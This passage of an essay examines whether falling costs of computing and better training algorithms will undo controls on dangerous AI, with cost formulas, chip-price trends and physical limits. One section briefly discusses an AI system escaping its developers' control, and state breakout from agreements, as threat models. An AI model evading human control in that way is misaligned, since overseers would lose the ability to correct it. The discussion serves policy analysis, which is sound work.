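# Falling costs of dangerous AI and whether any AI settlement can last

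## The argument that cheaper AI undoes any settlement

The cost of building an AI system of a given ability falls every year, because chips do more computing per dollar and researchers keep finding training methods that need less computing. This is good for most uses of AI, but it is a problem when an ability is so dangerous that governments want to keep it from most people, or from everyone. The usual ideas for doing so depend on advanced AI being expensive, because a government can watch ten companies with billion-dollar data centres but cannot easily watch everyone who owns a good computer.

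Some writers infer that no settlement can last, where a settlement is any arrangement (a treaty, a law, a balance of power) meant to stop people from building or misusing dangerous AI over the long run. Their target is above all the scarcity-based control, which works because some needed input, such as advanced chips, is expensive, rare or the product of a few firms. The argument has five premises:

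1. The cost of a fixed dangerous capability keeps falling.
2. That cost has no floor above what many actors can afford.
3. Existing and proposed controls depend on scarcity.
4. Among many capable actors, some will misuse the capability or lose control of it.
5. Defence does not get cheaper as fast as the capability does.

The conclusion is that a settlement must keep tightening its controls forever or fail. Premises 1 and 2 imply that many actors will eventually be able to afford the capability. If the controls worked only because those actors could not afford it (premise 3), the controls will stop working. Some of the new actors will then do harm, on purpose or by accident (premise 4), and nobody will have a defence good enough to absorb it (premise 5). The authorities can delay this by policing smaller quantities of computing, but they will have to keep lowering the limit as the cost falls.

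The argument depends on premise 2 because a cost can fall every year forever and still never drop below ten million dollars, if the yearly cuts shrink fast enough. Evidence of a steep decline today therefore supports premise 1 but does not show whether premise 2 is true.

Premise 4 depends heavily on how many actors have the capability. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then about 1% with ten actors and about 63% with a thousand. Real actors are neither alike nor independent, but this simplified case shows why someone who is relaxed about a few well-run laboratories might still worry about a much larger number of actors.

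### What training costs, and why it falls

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model does its task well. Running the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer costs far less than training the model, although a company with millions of users may spend a great deal on inference in total.

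Both activities consist of arithmetic, which specialists count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The work runs on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100. One training run of nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small language models, took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s did this in 3.04 hours, so each chip performed about 500 trillion operations a second.

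People in the field call this computing "compute", and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 230,000 times the nanochat run. Such thresholds appeal to regulators partly because chips and operations can be counted before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

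The money needed to train a model to a fixed ability follows from three quantities:

cost = reference compute / (algorithmic efficiency × price-performance)

Reference compute is the number of operations the ability required in a base year. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have since cut that requirement, so it equals 1 in the base year. Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. With 2026 as the base year, the reference compute for the nanochat run is 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations, which cost $73 at about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

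Both kinds of progress are factors in the denominator, so their yearly improvements multiply. If methods become twice as efficient in a year and a dollar buys twice as many operations, the cost falls to a quarter, so either trend alone understates the decline.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a more general model, in which a model's performance depends on its compute budget, and the compute budget depends on the money spent. The simple division above is a special case that also assumes that a buyer pays the same per operation regardless of how many he buys, and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Neither assumption is exactly true. Pilz and colleagues' model also assumes that the developer has enough training data, and they warn that large training runs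 require talented engineers as well as money.

Their historical example is an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell at least 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.

One can check this against the two components. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better methods halved the compute needed for this same level of accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At those rates, over four years, chips should cut the cost by a factor of 4 and methods by a factor of about 40. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to roughly $6. The fit is close enough to suggest that the identity describes how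 costs actually fall, at least for this one task.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a more recent case. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. By the end of January 2026, he could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure over 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. His post on the project, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, gives a rental price of about $24 an hour for the eight chips, so the run cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

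Here too the factors multiply. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a 221-fold reduction due to both faster chips and better methods, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. The decline continued, and a week later the time on nanochat's leaderboard for this task was down to 2.76 hours.

Both examples probably overstate the general trend a little. They concern old abilities that researchers already knew were possible, and enthusiasts had a fixed score to work towards. The $73 covers one successful run but none of the experiments that led up to it. Neither an image classifier nor GPT-2 is dangerous, so the examples support premise 1 only by analogy. There is weaker evidence of a similar fall in cost for a larger model. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues recount that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match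 it for a tenth of the price.

A steady decline of this kind makes the starting price less of an obstacle than one might expect. The number of years until a capability becomes affordable is

years = log(starting cost / affordable cost) / log(yearly factor)

If a capability costs a billion dollars today, actors who can spend a million would have to wait about seven and a half years for it if costs fall at GPT-2's rate of 2.5-fold a year, or about five years at the classifier's rate of 3.8-fold. If the capability were ten times more expensive, the wait would grow by only two and a half years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one. These rates come from small, old models, so the calculations illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. But they show why people who believe the argument are unimpressed by how expensive the leading models are.

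The identity also gives "tighten without end" a definite meaning. Better methods weaken a legal threshold stated in FLOP, but cheaper chips do not. Both weaken a control that relies on expense alone. If someone in 2012 had set a FLOP threshold just low enough to catch the 93% classifier, they would have had to cut it by a factor of about 2.5 every year to keep catching that classifier.

### Where the argument comes from

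The best-known expression of the idea is a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. It plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months.

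In the sentence just before the parody, Yudkowsky argues seriously that more computing power reduces the theoretical understanding someone needs to build an AI but does nothing to help them build a safe one. Cheap hardware substitutes for insight, so the people who succeed may not know what they are doing. The eighteen months are there for the parody, and nobody has measured the IQ in question.

Yudkowsky makes other parts of the argument in the same chapter. He worries that a weapon tends to take less sophistication than the defence against it, which is close to premise 5, and points out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He also describes a world in which any single hostile AI could wipe out humanity and no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more of them. Safety would then require unanimity, which he regards as impossible because someone would eventually defect,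 just as the ace of clubs eventually turns up if you keep dealing from a deck. But he thought this balance of abilities unlikely. He expected that the first AI past some critical level would probably decide the matter, for good or ill, before a long series of cheaper ones came along.

A later forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, restates the quip with the numbers left blank (x IQ points every y years) and fairly criticizes it as vague. The post asks what sets the rate and whether it has been constant since science began. It tentatively suggests that economic growth drives most of it, which would make the danger very hard to separate from prosperity. It also distinguishes the "law" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which on the post's reading asks what would happen if devastating weapons were cheap, whereas the "law" holds that they are getting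 cheaper.

Pilz and colleagues offered a model in place of the joke, adapting earlier work by Tucker and colleagues (2020) on what happens when AI needs less data. Their policy conclusions are milder than those of the five-premise argument. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for a general audience, Heim and Pilz accept that dangerous abilities spread even if the leading companies keep their models to themselves. They expect only a short "critical period" between when an ability first appears and when groups with far less money get it. They argue that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the worst risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare.

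In effect, Heim and Pilz accept premise 1 and a good part of premises 3 and 4. They leave premise 5 open because falling costs also let the biggest spenders build stronger models and perhaps use them for defence. They think this could work for software, where a stronger model might find security flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but they are much less hopeful about biotechnology.

### Misuse, loss of control and breakout

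"Dangerous capability" covers at least three different things, and there is no reason to expect their costs to fall along the same curve.

Someone may misuse a narrow ability, such as finding flaws in software or designing a pathogen. The relevant cost is the cost to the poorest person who would want to do this, and it may already be low. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host. Such models could help a bioweapons project and may need little training compute, in which case a compute threshold aimed at the largest models would never have covered them. But an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and better AI chips do not make a laboratory cheaper.

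An AI may also escape its developers' control. This can happen without malice if a developer is careless or unlucky, so premise 4 is easier to satisfy than in the case of misuse. Pilz and colleagues expect that evading human control will require high performance, so the ability will appear first among the largest spenders. If they are right, the cost will start high, and for some years a regulator will have only a few companies to supervise. How far the cost can then fall depends on the minimum computing power such a system needs to run, which we cannot determine from the price of today's models.

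Finally, a state may break out of an agreement and race to build an AI that would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. A large state can already pay for this, so premise 2 holds for it, and premise 4 depends on whether its government would think cheating worthwhile. Falling costs still matter, since a smaller project takes less time and is easier to hide. But the state has to beat whatever its rivals have, so the ability it needs is not fixed. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a small lead may bring outsized rewards where AI systems compete directly. The price of matching last year's best model can therefore collapse while the price of being ahead goes up. The other parties to an agreement need to estimate how large a facility a state could conceal and how many months it would need.

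## How fast computing gets cheaper and where that stops

Price-performance is the easier to measure of the two factors that lower the cost of training, because chips have prices and published speeds. Its limit is also easier to identify, because every operation uses some energy.

### What makes an operation cheaper

Most of the long-run progress has come from smaller transistors, the electrical switches that a chip flips to do arithmetic. Smaller transistors take less energy to flip, and more of them fit on the same piece of silicon. Chipmakers have shrunk them for decades, but this may be coming to an end. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing of transistors only shrinks from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If the spacing shrinks that much in both directions, the same area will hold about 1.6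 times as many transistors. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic. *Predicting GPU Performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, mentions a 2021 estimate that density could rise a further 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack transistors in layers.

The other ways of making operations cheaper are savings a chipmaker can make only once. One is to use shorter numbers. A model's parameters need few digits, so developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 4-bit multiplication needs about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. But a number must have at least one bit, and a model may lose accuracy long before its numbers get that short.

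Specialised designs save money because a general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to determine the next operation, whereas an AI chip shares that control circuitry among thousands of arithmetic units. Figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of this saving remains. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of these (about 49,000) serve 16-bit arithmetic, even a perfectly specialised chip would gain only a factor of about ten, because a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800.

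Competition and larger production volumes also make computing cheaper, mostly by reducing profit margins. In Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap may be Nvidia's margin, because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make. Competitors could close the gap, but after that, cutting margins could not lower prices any further.

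These one-off savings have contributed a good deal to recent progress. Epoch AI finds that the raw number of operations a graphics chip can do per second has grown by only around 20% a year, and that shorter numbers and special circuits for AI arithmetic added further gains.

### How fast prices have fallen

In an older series from Epoch AI, leading AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. That series compares chips at their release prices, adjusts for inflation and includes a share of the cost of the server that houses them. Epoch AI's latest figure is 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This newer series covers 24 chips and, for each quarter, divides the total speed of the chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Because it leaves out servers and gives more weight to popular chips,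 its higher figure does not show that progress has sped up.

It also depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Price-performance grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024, and then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its newer Blackwell chips. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, growth averaged about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives the estimate more support. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

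The newer series measures speed by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores no higher, although its buyer may well benefit. Running a model also requires moving its parameters in and out of memory, as well as doing arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The hardware has therefore improved faster for inference than a count of operations suggests.

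Energy use per operation has fallen similarly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that operations per joule double about every two years. This matters little to buyers today because they spend most of their money on hardware, but it will matter more if hardware keeps getting cheaper.

### Better chips and higher prices in 2026

The purchase-price series ends in 2025, just before a severe shortage of memory. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the working memory that holds a model's parameters during a calculation. Memory makers gave priority to the expensive stacked kind that sits next to an AI processor, which reduced the supply of other kinds. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports estimates by the market researcher TrendForce that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40%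 in the third, and will rise another 20% in the fourth. Together these increases would triple the price. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

DRAM supply may tighten further before it recovers. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less over the following two to three quarters. Nvidia is reportedly considering eight layers of memory instead of twelve in its coming Rubin Ultra chip. The same supply of DRAM would then go into 50% more chips, but each chip would have a third less memory.

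The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. People in the industry had expected it to fall sharply once Blackwell chips arrived. Server makers had raised their prices by more than their memory costs had increased, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres, which made the shortage worse. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites later data from the firm Ornn showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. At a trend of 49% a year, a 35% increase undoes nine months of progress and a 120% increase undoes two years.

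How much a particular buyer lost is less certain, because the measures differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 for actual transactions. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price to $4.50. The nanochat run that cost $73 in January, at $3 per chip-hour, would have cost between $67 and $109 at these rates.

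Rising wafer prices matter less. A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers have begun to receive notices of increases for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible similar increase for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, though TSMC has not confirmed it. Even if both increases happen and buyers of finished chips pay a full 20% more, that would undo less than six months of the usual fall in computing prices.

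Limits on power affect how many chips companies can run more than they affect the cost of each operation. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But electricity costs much less than chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of power for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023. A company that badly wants more computing can therefore pay several times the normal price for electricity without raising its total costs much.

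Computing became more expensive to rent in 2026, even though chips kept improving. For buyers, the fall in price at least slowed and may have reversed, but nobody has a complete figure for the year yet. Prices were high because demand outran supply, and they could fall quickly if new factories open or the AI boom ends. A government that relied on high prices to keep dangerous AI out of reach would be depending on a shortage that chip companies are spending heavily to end.

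### The physical limit

The most basic limit concerns the erasure of information. A memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 regardless of what it held, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow this reduction for free, and the cell must pass some heat to its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

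minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times what present chips achieve.

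Ordinary chips cannot get close to that ceiling. Ho and colleagues estimate a more realistic one for CMOS, the standard technology for making processors, by adding up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to flip transistors. If a transistor used only Landauer's minimum, random thermal motion would keep flipping it. A reliable one needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy. Each operation also takes many flips. A bare 4-bit multiplier has around 300 transistors, of which about 30 flip in a typical step. A practical chip may need as many as 3,000 flips once it includes control circuitry.

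The second part is the energy used by the wires between the transistors. Each wire stores charge, which the chip supplies and then discards whenever the signal changes. Shorter wires need less charge, but the capacitance of a given length has barely changed in fifteen years. Lower voltages would help even more, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues allow for a reduction to 0.1 volts, and think that complex circuits would stop working reliably at voltages well above the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts.

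Most of these quantities are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from each range and looked at the distribution of results. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. After dividing the ceiling by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, they find room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is about a factor of five either way, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

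How much time this leaves depends on which past rate we extrapolate. Efficiency has recently improved by 40% a year, but Ho and colleagues also cite a slower rate for computers since 2000, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, or about 29% a year.

| Improvement left, starting from the H100 | Years at 40% a year | Years at a doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 11 | 14 |
| 207-fold | 16 | 21 |
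| 1,000-fold | 21 | 27 |

The H100 came out in 2022, so the central estimate puts the end of this progress between 2038 and 2043. This estimate already assumes smaller transistors, shorter wires and much lower voltages than anyone can achieve today, whereas earlier predictions of the end of Moore's law often concerned particular manufacturing methods, for which engineers found substitutes. But the estimate excludes some real alternatives, including optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. If some new technology reached Landauer's bound, progress at 40% a year could continue for about 44 years.

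Reversible computing might even go past that bound, which applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, and recovers most of the energy in its transistors instead of turning it into heat. But the charge has to move slowly, so each chip does less work per second and the same job needs more chips. That isn't worthwhile as long as hardware costs far more than electricity. Present circuits would also need substantial redesign. Reversible computing therefore makes it hard to claim that physics sets a permanent floor on the cost of computing, but it does little to make computing cheaper in the next decade or two.

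### Paying for the next generation of chips

Progress could also stop because it is no longer profitable. A factory for a new generation of chips is a huge fixed cost, and the price per operation falls only if the owner can spread that cost over enough sales. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, attributes a planned TSMC price rise to more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of building factories abroad. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, notes that the plan came shortly after the company announced a $100 billion investment in the United States.

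For now, demand from AI companies easily covers these costs. Epoch AI's sales data show about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to keep pace. Ten more years of that growth would raise annual spending to about $35 trillion, more than the United States now produces in a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine's hardware in 2030 would cost $200 billion, about as much as buyers spent on all the chips in Epoch AI's data for 2025.

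So spending must slow down well before chips reach the physical limit. Chips could still improve, as they did in decades when demand grew far more slowly, but there would be less money for new factories and probably a longer wait between generations. In the short run, though, a slump might make computing cheaper for small buyers. If AI companies stopped expanding, Nvidia would have to cut its margins and cloud companies would have to rent out idle chips for whatever they could get.

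### What cheaper hardware can do on its own

Hardware accounts for only a modest part of the fall in AI costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Hardware gains of 1.49-fold a year explain between a sixth and a quarter of that fall, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models must explain most of the rest.

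Better hardware alone would still lower costs a lot. If computing per dollar grew 49% a year, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about 17 years. At the rate GPT-2 got cheaper, that would take seven and a half years.

The cost of electricity would eventually stop the price of computing from falling. An H100 that rents for $3 an hour uses about 7 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 18 cents including its share of the rest of the data centre's power, because AI chips use only about 40% of the total. If hardware became free, the price of an operation could fall 17- to 43-fold. If chips and data centres also became 207 times as energy-efficient, it could fall 3,500- to 9,000-fold. At the present rate, that would take a little over 20 years. This is optimistic, because hardware will never be free and the last part of the fall would have to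 come after transistors had stopped improving.

In that case the billion-dollar capability would eventually cost between about $110,000 and $280,000, though uncertainty about chip efficiency could make these figures five times higher or lower. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not. If the capability costs $100 million today, the same calculation gives $11,000 to $28,000, about the price of a car. Cheaper hardware can thus support premise 1 for perhaps two more decades. Whether the remaining cost would then keep many actors out, as someone who rejects premise 2 would hope, depends on how much computing the capability needs.

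## How fast better algorithms cut the computing needed

Algorithmic efficiency, the other factor that lowers the cost of training, is much harder to measure than price-performance. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and nobody retrains old models every year to measure how much less computing the same results now take.

### Comparing an old method with a new one

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how much computing each one needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express the answer as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C), which satisfies

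performance of the old method with C operations = performance of the new method with C / f(C) operations

If f(10²²) is 5, the new method needs only 2 × 10²¹ operations to match what the old one achieves with 10²². The gain depends on C because a method may save proportionally more in large runs than in small ones. Most studies have assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, which lets them express a year's progress as a single number.

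The best-known estimate, a threefold fall per year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI that covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, the study used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

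With this approach, it is hard to tell whether bigger computing budgets or better methods improved a model, because the two grew together. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten.

Predicting text is also only a small part of what people now want from a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single number for its overall ability. They then assumed that

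ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share the same methods. With k known, they could work out b for other models and see how quickly it rose among the leading ones. The yearly fall in the computing needed is then

yearly factor = e^(yearly rise in b / k)

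On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. But k is in an exponent, so a small error in it changes the factor a lot. Two of the Llama families imply 4- and 5-fold progress a year, and the third implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of many levels of ability, it tracks how the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The decline was about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold a year at the median level.

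This method needs no estimate of k, but it always picks the model that used the least computing, so one mistakenly low compute figure can set the whole trend. Two such mistakes had raised an early version of the result to 200-fold. The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The post's overall best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range | Years until computing needed falls 1,000-fold |
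|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 3.9 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

### Why the estimates differ

These estimates partly measure different things. The first two are mainly about the frontier, where better methods help developers build models more capable than any before. MIRI's post is about catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to match an ability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier because later developers know that the ability is possible, may know roughly how it was first achieved, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. MIRI's estimate includes gains from training on those outputs, whereas Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew had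 learned from stronger ones.

Premise 1 is about the cost of a fixed capability, so catch-up progress is the relevant kind. But the fastest catch-up rates come from a period when a few companies kept building stronger models that others could learn from. If an agreement held everyone to the same limit, there would be no stronger model to learn from.

Post-training accounts for another part of the difference. In this later stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Spread over the two and a half years of MIRI's data, that comes to about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 2.8-fold from the 2024 study gives 7-fold, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. But such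 a switch happens only once, and reasoning models use much more computing for each answer, so developers have moved some of the computing from training to inference.

The rest of the gap between 7-fold and MIRI's figures probably comes from copying, noise, and developers training their models for the benchmarks used to judge them, though some of it may be real progress. MIRI compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the computing, which is a rate of 40-fold a year. The newer model had learned to reason, but the two were about equally good even before post-training.

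*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that seem to agree on a slower rate: the 2024 study; a guess of 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; and *The Price of Progress*, which puts efficiency gains at around 3-fold a year. Their agreement is weak evidence because the 2024 study measured pre-training, whereas *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running finished models. For the whole training process, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of 10-fold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. So pre-training at the frontier has probably improved about 3-fold a year or somewhat less, and catch-up has been faster, though more likely near 10-fold than 60-fold.

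### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by looking for the individual improvements behind the 2024 study's total, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, and swapped one modern part at a time for an older one, which is called an ablation. They measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

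Most of the modern parts each saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the individual effects of all the improvements, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain. Used together, they gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so some of the effects must have overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues relied on published estimates for three other improvements: about 2-fold for models that use only part of their network for each word, 3-fold for better training data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. This brings the total to 76-fold and leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

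Larger runs seem to explain most of it. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the loss of both fell along a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. For the modern Transformer, A is 86.2 and a is 0.093, while for the LSTM they are 39.7 and 0.067. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so it benefits more from extra computing. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the Transformer's compute gives approximately

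f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain is about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 50 at 10¹⁹, and it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 don't behave like this. Models with and without them improved at almost the same rate as they grew.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in computing on a larger model. In 2022 the researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and text should grow about equally. The old advice did little harm in small runs but wasted more and more computing as runs got larger.

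Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as representative of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the computing needed 352-fold, the correction cut it 3.7-fold, and everything else cut it 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000 might be due to better data, improvements they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

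Those errors could be large. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and the extrapolation reaches runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860-fold, even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might also narrow the gap. But the Transformer's advantage did grow from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

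If they are right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms actually came from growth in computing. Suppose a developer uses the same modern Transformer design every year but keeps making it larger. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with the previous year's Transformer. Fast progress relative to the methods of 2012 therefore does not guarantee any progress relative to those of 2026.

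### What small developers gain

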